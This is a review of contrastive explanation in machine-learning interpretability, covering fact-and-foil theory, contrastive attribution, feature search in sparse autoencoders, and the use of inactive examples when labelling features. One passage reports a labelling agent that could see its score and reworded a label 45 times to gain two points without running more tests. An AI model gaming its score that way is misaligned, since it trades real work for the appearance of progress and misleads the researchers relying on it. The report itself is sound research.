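In *The Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen asks why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve, but a poor answer to why he chose an apple rather than another fruit. Both questions are about the same event, but they compare it with different alternatives, which people usually leave unstated.

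Peter Lipton, another philosopher, called the thing that happened the fact and the alternative that didn't happen the foil. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the terms with an imaginary program that identifies small animals in pictures. Here is part of the simplified table it uses:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | 2 |
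| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | 4 |

Suppose the program answers "fly", which is the fact. If the foil is "beetle", the explanation is that the animal has five eyes rather than two. If the foil is "bee", the explanation is that the animal has two wings rather than four and no stinger. The number of eyes is left out of the second explanation because bees also have five. The two explanations share no features, and neither includes the six legs, which all three animals have.

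In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that a contrastive explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. For example, untreated syphilis can cause paresis, but it explains why Smith rather than Jones developed the disease only if Jones didn't also have syphilis. Lipton compares this with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in every relevant way except one. Real cases usually differ in several ways, and Lipton leaves open how to explain such cases.

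Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that AI systems should give contrastive explanations. People usually want to know about a difference, even if they mention only the fact. An explanation of the difference can leave out every cause that the fact and foil share, and the choice of foil shows which part of the decision the person finds puzzling. (Some philosophers disagree that all explanation works this way. Van Bouwel and Weber, for example, think that people who are simply curious may ask "why?" with no foil in mind.)

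The three jobs in interpretability start from different things and compare different things:

| Job | Starting point | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a decision | A model's output | That output and another possible output | The parts of the input that favoured it |
| Finding a feature | A concept | Inputs with the concept and inputs without it | One or more features |
| Naming a feature | A feature | Inputs on which it is active and inputs on which it is not | A label |

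### Explaining a decision

GPT-2 predicts "barking" after the words "Can you stop the dog from". One way to explain this is to erase each input word in turn and measure how far the score for "barking" falls. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) points out that such methods often give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from". "From" matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit.

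Their contrastive version subtracts the fall in the foil's score. If $q$ is the score that the model gives a possible next word, $x$ is the input and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without word $i$, the importance of word $i$ is

$$S_i = \big[q(\text{fact} \mid x) - q(\text{fact} \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(\text{foil} \mid x) - q(\text{foil} \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern matches their example:

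| Word erased | Fall for "barking" | Fall for "crying" | Fall for "walking" | Importance against "crying" | Importance against "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| from | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The word "from" looks most important to the model's choice of "barking" when there is no foil (an alternative output to compare it with), but not when there is one. "Dog" explains why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it chose "barking" rather than "walking", since people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

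Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines which of two words is correct. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across twelve kinds of sentence and two models, the contrastive methods generally ranked the deciding word higher than the ordinary methods, which sometimes did no better than random scores. The contrastive explanations also helped people predict which of two words the model would choose. The grammar test assumes that the model relies on the word a linguist would point to, which is plausible but not certain.

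Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had already developed a method for classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. A classifier's last layer scores each answer by multiplying the internal state $h$ by a vector for that answer. The choice between fact and foil therefore depends only on the difference between two vectors, $u = w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}$. Jacovi and colleagues keep the part of $h$ that lies along $u$ and discard the rest:

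$$C(h) = \frac{u u^{\top}}{u^{\top} u}\, h$$

One of the classifiers Jacovi and colleagues studied decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Such models often use a shortcut, answering "follows" when all the main words in the second sentence also appear in the first. Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about this overlap and measured how much the probability of "follows" fell relative to each foil. It fell by 0.433 against "neither" but only 0.006 against "contradicts". A single importance score for overlap would have hidden this difference.

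Their method does not explain why a neuron has a particular activation, which a feature label has to do. They explicitly set this question aside.

Later work has applied the same idea to explanations written in sentences. *RewardExplainer* (2026) studies reward models, which score a language model's responses, by describing how a target response differs from a foil. A judge then grades the description, which loses a mark for selectivity if any part of it applies equally to the foil. A similar rule would penalise the label "belt" for the feature that responds to "under someone's belt" if the foil were a passage about clothes.

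A sentence that separates fact from foil may still have played no part in the decision. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tests this by asking models to choose a candidate and name a fact that a rejected rival lacks, then adding that fact to the rival's profile. This changed the models' choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and the result held whichever model was left out of the analysis. There was less evidence that the fact mattered more in the named rival's profile than in the profile of someone the model had not mentioned, and that result depended on a single model. A researcher can test a feature label in a similar way, by adding the named property to a passage that does not activate the feature and checking whether the feature becomes active.

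People also seem to benefit from contrastive explanations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations got longer as the agents' reasoning became more complex, but the median length of contrastive ones did not increase. Participants who read the contrastive ones reported more trust and better understanding. However, participants rated their own understanding, and people can feel they understand a system when they don't. The paper advises making sure the foil matches what the user expected, for instance by having the user state it.

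Language models may not guess the foil reliably. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg gave people and four language models 15 short stories, each with a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and asked which of three contrasts the questioner meant: Sally rather than Frank, opening the window rather than leaving it shut, or opening it rather than turning on the air conditioning. Llama 3.1 70B matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 stories and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two much smaller models matched it in 6 and 5, about what guessing would give. Newer models may do better, but stating the foil is easy enough.

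### Finding a feature from a concept

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA instead of text. Neither a language model nor a biologist can look at the DNA sequences that activate a feature and see what they have in common. Researchers studying Evo 2's features therefore started with a concept the model had probably learned and looked for features that matched it.

One such concept is coding DNA, the parts of a genome that contain instructions for making proteins. The method, called contrastive feature search, takes a long stretch of DNA and records the activations of all 32,768 features at each position. For every feature $i$, it then compares the average activation in coding and non-coding regions:

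$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{coding}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{non-coding}}$$

The ten or so features with the largest differences become candidates for further tests.

The subtraction removes features that are equally active in both kinds of region. In an invented example using DNA from a bacterium, a feature for bacterial DNA has an average activation of 6.0 in both coding and noncoding regions, while another feature averages 2.0 in coding regions and 0.1 elsewhere. Ranking features by their average in coding regions would put the bacterial feature first, but its difference is zero, while the other feature's is 1.9.

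This is close to Mill's method, and it works well here because both kinds of region come from the same genome. But the researcher chooses the concept before the search begins. A feature can score highly by responding to anything more common in coding regions, even if it does not represent coding DNA itself.

### Features that looked like reasoning

Researchers have used the same kind of search to look for features that represent reasoning in language models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma and colleagues tested the resulting features and found that many respond to words common in written reasoning. For example, a feature that is active only on the word "Wait" could separate reasoning from ordinary text without representing reasoning.

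They compared each of two collections of reasoning text with general web text. One collection contained difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the other contained questions from many fields. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and collection, they kept the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. By the usual standards, these features separated the two fairly well.

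The next step was to find the words that activated each feature most and insert a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this raised activation enough for 45% to 90% of the features to count as at least weakly driven by those words. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features fell into the strongest category.

Some features did not respond to inserted words, and Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 of these from each main combination a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro read a feature's strongest examples and guessed what pattern it responded to. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

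- text that had the pattern but no reasoning, which counted if its activation was more than half of the highest value on the original examples
- paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, which counted if their activation was below 5% of that value

Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three of each. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", or on formal phrases such as "We are given".

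Ma and colleagues also show why a sparse autoencoder might preserve such cues better than the content of the reasoning. Suppose a model's state has a cue of size 1 along one direction, and the content also has a total size of 1 but is spread across 100 other directions, so its size along each is typically about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. If all the directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty shrinks every activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue falls from 1 to 0.8, but about 95% of the content activations become zero. Measured by squared size, the autoencoder keeps 64% of the cue and about 1% of the content.

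The results give strong reason for caution about contrastive search, but they don't show that these models lack features for reasoning. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the relevant information could be spread over many features, or a feature could respond to both a phrase and some part of the reasoning. Tian and colleagues also found that even features with high-scoring labels sometimes miss inputs they should respond to, so failing on three paraphrases in the counterexample test may not be enough to reject a feature.

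The choice of comparison text probably explains part of the problem. Lipton thought a sensible contrast needs a fact and foil with largely similar histories, but a worked mathematics solution and a random web page differ in subject, tone, vocabulary and layout as well as reasoning. A search that compares them will find features for any of these differences. A closer comparison would pair solutions that reason through a problem with texts on the same problem, in the same style, that don't.

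### Naming a feature, and what triads add

Someone who wants to name a feature has its activations but no concept yet. The standard request for a label doesn't specify a foil, so a label as broad as "belt" can seem good enough. Some researchers now include passages that don't activate the feature in the explainer's prompt, and the CE-Bench benchmark assesses features using contrasting pairs of stories.

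A triad has something in common with each of the three jobs. It makes the foil explicit, as Yin and Neubig's method does, although its foil is a real third element rather than an output the model might have given. Like contrastive feature search, it is used to find a difference between cases, and like a prompt with inactive passages, it is used to get an answer in words. But in contrastive feature search, the researcher chooses the relevant difference in advance, such as coding versus non-coding or reasoning versus other text, whereas in a triad the respondent supplies the dimension of contrast. In Kelly's version, the respondent also decides which two elements belong together.

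That freedom can be a problem when the aim is to name a particular feature. If an explainer is given three passages without their activations, it may choose a distinction unrelated to the feature. If the researcher says which two passages are active, the grouping is fixed and the explainer chooses only the dimension.

A triad can also repeat the mistake in the search for reasoning features. Suppose that a feature responds to "Let's break down", and an explainer sees two active mathematics solutions and an inactive news report. It will probably answer "reasoning–reporting". A better triad would include an active passage with no reasoning and an inactive passage with plenty of it:

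| Passage | Contains reasoning | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| A solution that begins "Let's break down this equation" | Yes | Active |
| A recipe that begins "Let's break down this dish" | No | Active |
| A solution that begins "Subtract 3 from both sides" | Yes | Inactive |

The label "reasoning" no longer works, because it applies to the inactive passage and not to the recipe. The explainer has to find something else that the first two passages share, and the opening phrase is an obvious candidate. The researcher doesn't need to suspect the phrase beforehand and only has to look for passages whose activations conflict with that label. However, the recipe and the second solution might have led to the same answer as a pair, so the improvement comes from choosing a better contrast, not necessarily from using three passages.

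## Do examples that leave a feature silent improve its label?

Inactive examples usually improve labels a little, but the effect depends heavily on which ones the explainer sees. In one study of image models, inactive images that closely resembled the active ones led to better labels, but in another they led to worse labels than no inactive images at all. Most of this evidence comes from image models, but most features researchers want to name are in language models. None of the experiments used triads or grids.

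### Describing the difference between two sets

The idea began as a way to compare collections of text. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 samples from two collections and asked it to complete a sentence about the difference. The model proposed descriptions such as "is military-related", and a second model checked each on a larger sample. On 54 tasks, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 matched the human description 7% of the time without special training. Training and checking raised this to 61%, and a 175-billion-parameter version reached 76%.

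Two collections usually differ in many ways, and the user may care about only one of them. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) therefore adds the user's goal to the prompt. For example, someone comparing reports from people who took two different drugs can ask for differences in side effects. On artificial problems with known answers, models given the goal were correct 12% more often.

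Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, extended the method to pictures. Their system, VisDiff, writes a caption for each of 20 images from set $A$ and 20 from set $B$, and GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences. A ranking step then tests each proposal $y$ on all the images. In its simplest form, the score is

$$s_y = (\text{share of } A \text{ that fits } y) - (\text{share of } B \text{ that fits } y)$$

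Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of sets with known differences. They sorted 150 of these by difficulty (the scores give half credit for a partial match):

| Difficulty | Example of a pair | Score for the first answer | Best score in the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Dogs or cats playing in a park | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Medium | SUVs or sedans on the road | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Hard | People doing yoga or meditating in the mountains | 0.61 | 0.80 |

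A close contrast rules out more labels than a distant one, but it is also harder to put into words.

Dunlap and colleagues also tried turning each image into a vector, subtracting one set's average vector from the other's, and asking a model to describe the result. This works when one set has something extra, since "clipart of an image" minus "an image" leaves "clipart". But "cat" minus "dog" doesn't correspond to anything, and the method scored only 0.12 on the hard pairs.

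(Newer systems work with far larger sets. *LatentDiff* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to help find the images that best distinguish one set from another.)

The same year, *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) used contrast to name features. Its method, FALCON, crops the images that activate a feature most, finds matching captions and ranks their words. It then does the same for images with low activations and removes the words that appear in both lists. Suppose the active images produce "cat", "carton" and "box", and the inactive ones produce "cat" and "sofa". FALCON would keep "carton" and "box". If one inactive image also showed a box, FALCON would remove "box" too, even though it was nearly right. Only about 20% of individual neurons met FALCON's criteria for an explanation, so Kalibhat and colleagues turned to groups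 of features that are active together.

Inactive examples are now fairly common in explainers' prompts. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a relative of the sparse autoencoder, gives GPT-4o ten tokens with the highest activations and fifteen with zero activation, each with five tokens of context on either side. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes new labels from ten active and ten inactive documents. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses 25 active and 25 inactive examples, and found that adding the written findings for each X-ray did not increase the number of interpretable features. Testing whether the inactive examples themselves help requires comparing labels written with and without them, which two 2026 studies did for image models.

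### Contrastive Semantic Projection

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, pair every strongly active image with a similar inactive one. They measure similarity with CLIP, a model that turns both images and text into vectors, so that a picture of a cat lies close to the word "cat". For an active image $x^+$, the partner is

$$x^- = \underset{x:\ a(x) < \mu}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x) \rangle$$

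Here $\phi(x)$ is the CLIP vector for image $x$, scaled to length 1, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is larger for more similar images. The feature's activation on $x$ is $a(x)$, and its average over the collection is $\mu$. The partner is the most similar image on which the feature's activation is below average.

Their first experiment tested whether these pairs help a model write labels. They took the 200 features with the highest average activation in a sparse autoencoder for CLIP. For each feature, they gave a vision-language model either nine active images or the same nine images and their partners, and had it write three labels. With active images alone, they asked it what all the images shared; with both sets, they asked what the first set shared and the second lacked.

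Adding contrast raised the number of distinct labels from 390 to 529, out of 600 in each condition, and the average label length from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. For one feature, the active images showed women in many settings, while the paired contrast images mostly showed men. The labels for this feature described activities without contrast and women with it.

Bouanani and colleagues also checked the labels against activations on real images, since longer and more varied labels are not necessarily more accurate. They used a second image-and-text model, SigLIP, to score how well each label fitted each image, then correlated these scores with the feature's activations. Contrast improved this correlation for all but one of the explainers tested, with the largest gain, 18%, for the 38-billion-parameter explainer. The prompt changed along with the images, so the gain can only be attributed to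 the two changes together.

### Removing what two images share

The second experiment was about choosing labels from a list. An earlier method called SemanticLens averages the CLIP vectors of the active images and picks the label whose vector is closest. If most of the images show a cat in a carton, "cat" can win even when the feature responds to cartons. Contrastive Semantic Projection, or CSP, first removes part of what each active image shares with its inactive partner:

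$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

The inner product measures how far the active image's vector points in the direction of its partner's. The formula subtracts a fraction $\gamma$ of that shared component, from none of it at $\gamma = 0$ to all of it at $\gamma = 1$. CSP then adds up the results for all the pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label whose vector has the largest inner product with the total.

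Suppose that "carton" and "cat" are directions at right angles, and that an active image has the vector (0.6, 0.8), which means 0.6 of carton and 0.8 of cat. Its partner shows a cat without a carton, so its vector is (0, 1). The inner product is 0.8. Full subtraction leaves (0.6, 0), and half leaves (0.6, 0.4). If "cat in a carton" lies midway between the two directions, the labels score as follows:

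| Label | No subtraction | Half ($\gamma = 0.5$) | Full ($\gamma = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Carton | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cat in a carton | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Full subtraction picks "carton", which is correct if the feature responds to all cartons. But if the feature responds only to cats in cartons, half subtraction gives the correct label. Only an empty carton could distinguish the two labels, so without one the choice depends on $\gamma$ rather than on evidence. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge this limit and have no principled way to set $\gamma$.

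They compared CSP with three other methods on 200 units from each of four image models or autoencoders, using 30 pairs of images per unit. The list of labels started with the names of ImageNet's categories, such as animals, plants and objects. In two further conditions, they added labels that a vision-language model had written from active images alone or from both kinds of image. To test a chosen label, they generated images from it and measured the unit's average activation as a percentage of its highest activation on real images. These are the averages across the four models:

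| Method | Category names only | Plus labels from active images | Plus labels from both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1 | 40.2 | 40.1 |
| CSP ($\gamma = 1$) | 40.9 | 43.9 | 45.0 |

CSP scores about five points higher than SemanticLens in every column. Part of this gain could come from the extra weight CSP gives to stronger activations, but removing the shared component does seem to help. When Bouanani and colleagues varied only $\gamma$, one model's score rose steadily up to full subtraction, and another's peaked at $\gamma = 0.9$.

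Contrast helped much less with writing the labels. Adding labels from active images raised scores by about three points. Using both kinds of image added roughly one more point for three methods and nothing for the fourth. The extra gain for CSP was statistically significant but small.

The gains were also smaller on the other two measures. One was the AUROC for separating 500 random photographs from images generated from the label. With category names only, CSP and Linear Explanations both scored 0.87, and SemanticLens scored 0.81. The other was the correlation with SigLIP's scores on real images, where CSP reached 24.2%, SemanticLens 23.3% and Linear Explanations 27.6%. Linear Explanations fits its labels to the whole range of activations, which is close to what this correlation measures. CSP seems better at finding labels for a unit's strongest responses than at finding labels that describe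 all its responses.

The subtraction can help or harm a label. It helped with one autoencoder feature whose top images nearly all contained both a spider and its web. Other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", which barely activated the feature. The paired images that left the feature inactive showed spiders and insects without webs, and CSP chose "spider web", which activated the feature strongly.

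Another feature responded to elephants, and the other methods labeled it as such. The inactive examples paired with it were other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, and CSP produced the label "elephant tree", the name of a plant. At half strength, it produced "African elephant". The difference between an elephant and a zebra has no name of its own, which is much the same problem that Dunlap and colleagues met with "cat" minus "dog".

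Subtraction is even riskier when all the images look alike. Bouanani and colleagues also tested 64 features of a model that examines photographs of skin, where the active and inactive sets had an average similarity of 0.96. For a pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves $1 - 0.96^2$, or 8%, of the vector's squared length. With eight diagnoses as labels, CSP at full strength had the lowest correlation of any method (12.2%, against 18.3% for SemanticLens).

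Contrast was more useful for writing labels in this medical test. When GPT-5.2 wrote extra labels from active images, the average correlation across the five methods rose from 16.5% to 18.3%. When it used both active and inactive images, the average reached 21.7%. For one feature, several methods had chosen "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. The inactive images were also trichoscopic close-ups, and CSP switched to "longitudinal nail streaks". With only 64 features, each method's average is uncertain by two or three points, so the ranking of the methods is also uncertain.

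### Random, near and generated images

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, compared several kinds of inactive image. They trained sparse autoencoders for models of computer-generated faces, cancer tissue and satellite photographs, and GPT-4.1 wrote a label for each feature. GPT-4.1 then tested each label by using it alone to sort up to 100 active and 100 inactive images it had not seen before. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, and guessing gives about 50%.

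For faces, they repeated the labelling with Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, but kept GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Inactive images shown | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL-8B | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Near, by feature activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Near, by the model's vectors | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
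| Generated | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

With GPT-4.1, including random inactive images gave higher scores than including none on all three datasets. The gains on faces and satellite photographs are clear, but the 0.6-point gain on tissue is smaller than the 0.9 points that Meissen and colleagues consider detectable. They also chose the other settings, such as the number of images and their layout, in experiments that included inactive images. This may have put the first row, which had none, at a slight disadvantage.

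A random image from a dataset of faces is another face, with eyes, hair and a similar position in the frame. If the feature is silent on it, the image rules out "face", "person" and "portrait" as labels. A mountain rules out none of the plausible labels in the example of cats in cartons, which is why random examples seemed unlikely to help there. Random satellite photographs have less in common than random faces do, and random passages of web text have less still. The gain on faces may therefore be a poor guide to how much random passages would help in labelling a language model's features.

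The generated images came from a pair of steps. Meissen and colleagues took the vector $z$ that the image model produced for a photograph and moved it along the feature's direction $v$ until the activation reached a chosen target $a^*$:

$$z^* = z + \frac{v}{\|v\|^2}\,\big(a^* - a(z)\big)$$

They did this once with a high target and once with a low one. A generative model then generated an image from each vector, so the two images should have differed only in the property the feature represents.

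For faces, this gave the best result with GPT-4.1. Many facial features are local additions such as glasses or hats, which a generator can remove without changing the rest of the picture. It worked less well for tissue and satellite images, where a feature may represent something spread across the whole picture. Meissen and colleagues ask what the counterpart of "open water" would be, which is the same difficulty as choosing a second pole for that feature.

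The better type of example also varied by feature. Of the 512 face features, 116 scored above 75% with both random and generated images, 60 only with random ones and 54 only with generated ones. Another 281 did not reach 75% with either. Always picking the better of the two labels would give an average F1 of 72.1%, compared with 67.2% for generated images alone. Some of that gain is luck, because the higher of two imperfect scores is more likely to be an overestimate.

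The number of examples mattered more than whether the labeler saw random inactive examples or none. With one image of each kind, GPT-4.1's labels for faces scored 48.2%, no better than guessing. With 24 of each, they scored 60.9%. For satellite images, the score rose from 63.4% to 69.7%. A triad has only three passages, two active and one inactive or the reverse, so a procedure based on triads would probably have to combine the answers to many of them.

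### Why did near examples help in one study and hurt in the other?

The two groups meant different things by "near". Bouanani and colleagues allowed only images with below-average activation, which is a strict rule for a sparse feature. If a feature is active on 1% of images, with an average activation of 5 on those, its overall average is 0.05, so the rule excludes nearly every image that activates it.

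Meissen and colleagues used the formula above to move an active image's vector to a target activation, then looked for the closest real image. The target was the middle of a range near the top of the inactive images' activations. In their best settings with GPT-4.1, it was the 90th percentile for faces, the 70th for tissue and the 75th for satellite photographs. They were therefore looking for images close to the boundary, and their rule doesn't limit the activation of the real image that the search returns. Some of the "inactive" images could have shown the property that the explainer was supposed to name.

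Even a strict limit on activation does not remove this problem, because features sometimes miss their own pattern. Suppose that a share $p$ of the images similar to an active one have the real property, and that the feature is active on a share $s$ of those and on none of the others. Among the similar images that leave the feature inactive, the share with the real property is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

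For a fairly reliable feature, with $s = 0.9$, about 9% of the inactive similar images have the property if half of all the similar images do. If the search is closer and 90% of the similar images have it, 47% of the inactive ones do. With random images and a property that occurs once in a thousand, only about 0.01% of the inactive ones have it.

An explainer that follows its instructions literally has to reject any label that fits one of the inactive images. With nine inactive images, it keeps the correct label 42% of the time if each image has a 9% chance of having the property, and 0.3% of the time if the chance is 47%. A sensible explainer would tolerate an exception or two, but it could easily choose a label that describes an accidental difference instead. The closest inactive images are therefore the most informative, unless they have the property, in which case they are the most misleading.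 Meissen and colleagues conclude from their own results that real images which differ only in the relevant property are rare.

The two studies also used scoring methods that favor different labels. If a feature responds to spider webs, changing its label from "spider" to "spider web" directly raises the score when the test generates images from the label and measures the activation. The same change may not raise the score when the test sorts active images from ordinary inactive ones, because few random photographs contain spiders or webs. A more specific label can even score lower if it excludes some of the active images.

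Meissen and colleagues show mathematically that a correct label may score only slightly higher than a wrong one that applies to nearly the same images. Suppose the correct label would score an F1 of $\varphi$, and a share $c$ of the images that fit each label also fit the other. If the errors are independent, the wrong label scores about $c\varphi$. With $\varphi = 0.80$ and $c = 0.95$, it scores 0.76, which is 0.04 lower than the correct label.

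Something similar happened in a test of the method on 14 facial attributes with known names. The generated labels scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true names. But the label for "red lipstick" was "Dark/Black Lipstick", and the label for "dark hair" was "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

The poor results for near images could come from contaminated examples or from a test that gives little credit for precision, so they don't show that close contrasts are useless. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. An experiment could settle this by running both selection rules on the same features, checking by eye how many of the inactive images have the real property, and testing every label against both random and near images.

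### Does a stronger explainer benefit more?

In the results for faces, contrast helped the less capable explainer more. Random inactive images raised the score by 14 points for labels from Qwen3-VL-8B and by only 4 for labels from GPT-4.1. Without contrast, Qwen's labels were barely better than guessing, so they had more room to improve. Even near images improved Qwen's labels, by about six points, but they made GPT-4.1's worse. However, the largest gain that Bouanani and colleagues report came from one of their biggest models.

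Extra information does not always help a weaker explainer. In 2024, EleutherAI tried asking for step-by-step reasoning, showing the activation of each marked token, and listing the output tokens that the feature promotes. None of these significantly improved the scores for features of GPT-2 or Llama 3 8B. The explainer, Llama 3 70B, tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels, perhaps because EleutherAI used a compressed version of it. These additions did not include inactive passages, so the results are a reason for caution about long prompts but not evidence against contrast.

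### Close negatives for language-model features

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) describe the nearest equivalent for text in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They look for sentences that leave the feature inactive despite resembling ones that activate it, and use them to test a proposed label. They also split each label into components, since a feature may respond to more than one thing, and build a tree of successive revisions.

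Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that the component format and the tree improved the labels, and that close negatives revealed biases in existing methods that random ones did not. These results support using close negatives to test labels. They are weaker evidence that adding close negatives to an ordinary prompt would improve labels, because the reported improvement comes from the new format and the repeated revision.

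Many researchers still use easier tests. *DECODE*, for instance, scores its labels against random inactive passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* makes a harder comparison using near passages, but only after the explainer has finished. A label that became more precise through a close contrast might show no improvement when tested against random passages.

### Agents that look for their own contrasts

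A major advantage of text over images for this work is that a language model can change a few words in a passage and leave the rest alone. The researcher can then run the new passage through the network to see whether the feature is still active, without having to find a suitable example in the corpus. Labelling agents, which are language models that can call tools and act on the results, test features this way.

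*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with several possible labels for a feature, writes texts to test each one, measures the feature's activations on those texts and revises the labels. Han and colleagues report that its labels were better than those of earlier methods, both for writing text that activates a feature and for predicting activations. The agent differs from a standard explainer in several ways, so the gain can't be credited to contrasting examples alone.

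Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent after examining 50 labels from EleutherAI's standard pipeline, now called Delphi. They judged 19 of the labels faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input to a feature that is about the model's output, two were factually wrong and three were unclear. Contrasting examples could plausibly have corrected 9 of the 50 labels, namely the seven that were too broad or too narrow and the two that were factually wrong. They would probably not help with features that mainly predict the next word.

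The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could test a label by writing four kinds of text: passages that should activate the feature, passages that should not, pairs that differed in only one element, and difficult cases designed to prove the label wrong. One feature appeared to respond to the word "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos, which did not activate the feature, and concluded that the feature responds to recorded evidence.

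Despite such cases, the average scores did not improve. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of labels for 27 features. The human labels came from interpretability researchers who could test their own prompts and amplify the features:

| Source of labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
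| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent and Delphi each had the best label for 13 features, and the human experts had the best label for one. A two-point difference on 27 features is too small to show that the agent was worse, but there is no sign of a benefit. The agent also cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

This is partly because the agent often ignored its own tests. It could see its score as it worked, and for one feature it reworded the label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without running more experiments. It sometimes replaced a good label with a worse one, or forgot an early result before writing its final answer.

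The scoring may also penalise careful labels. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human labels were more accurate, because they described weak activations as well as strong ones, but that the scorer could not reliably apply all the qualifications. They wrote the criteria for a good label themselves, so their judgement needs an independent check. A stronger scorer might also apply a long label more accurately than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

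If they are right, an explainer that used contrast well could still get a lower score for it, because "the word 'forever', but not its synonyms" is harder for a scorer to apply than "forever".

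## What happens when people or models must find the odd one out?

In intruder detection, a judge sees several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the one that doesn't. The test uses no label, so it avoids the problem of a careful label losing points because the scorer can't apply it.

The task resembles Kelly's triad, in which people also set one item apart from the rest. But Kelly asked them to put the difference into words as well, whereas here the judge only has to pick out the item.

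### Four passages and an intruder

The test comes from work on topic models, programs that group words by subject. In 2009, Chang and colleagues asked people to find the word that didn't belong in a topic. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the test to sparse autoencoder features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Their judges saw five passages of 32 tokens each. Four came from the same tenth of a feature's activation range, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. Paulo and Belrose marked the active tokens in the four passages and about as many random tokens in the intruder. A judge who guessed at random would be right 20% of the time.

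Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the other passages had the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Other people might do worse. The score for each feature is a rough estimate because it comes from only 10 to 20 sets of passages. With 15 sets and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points.

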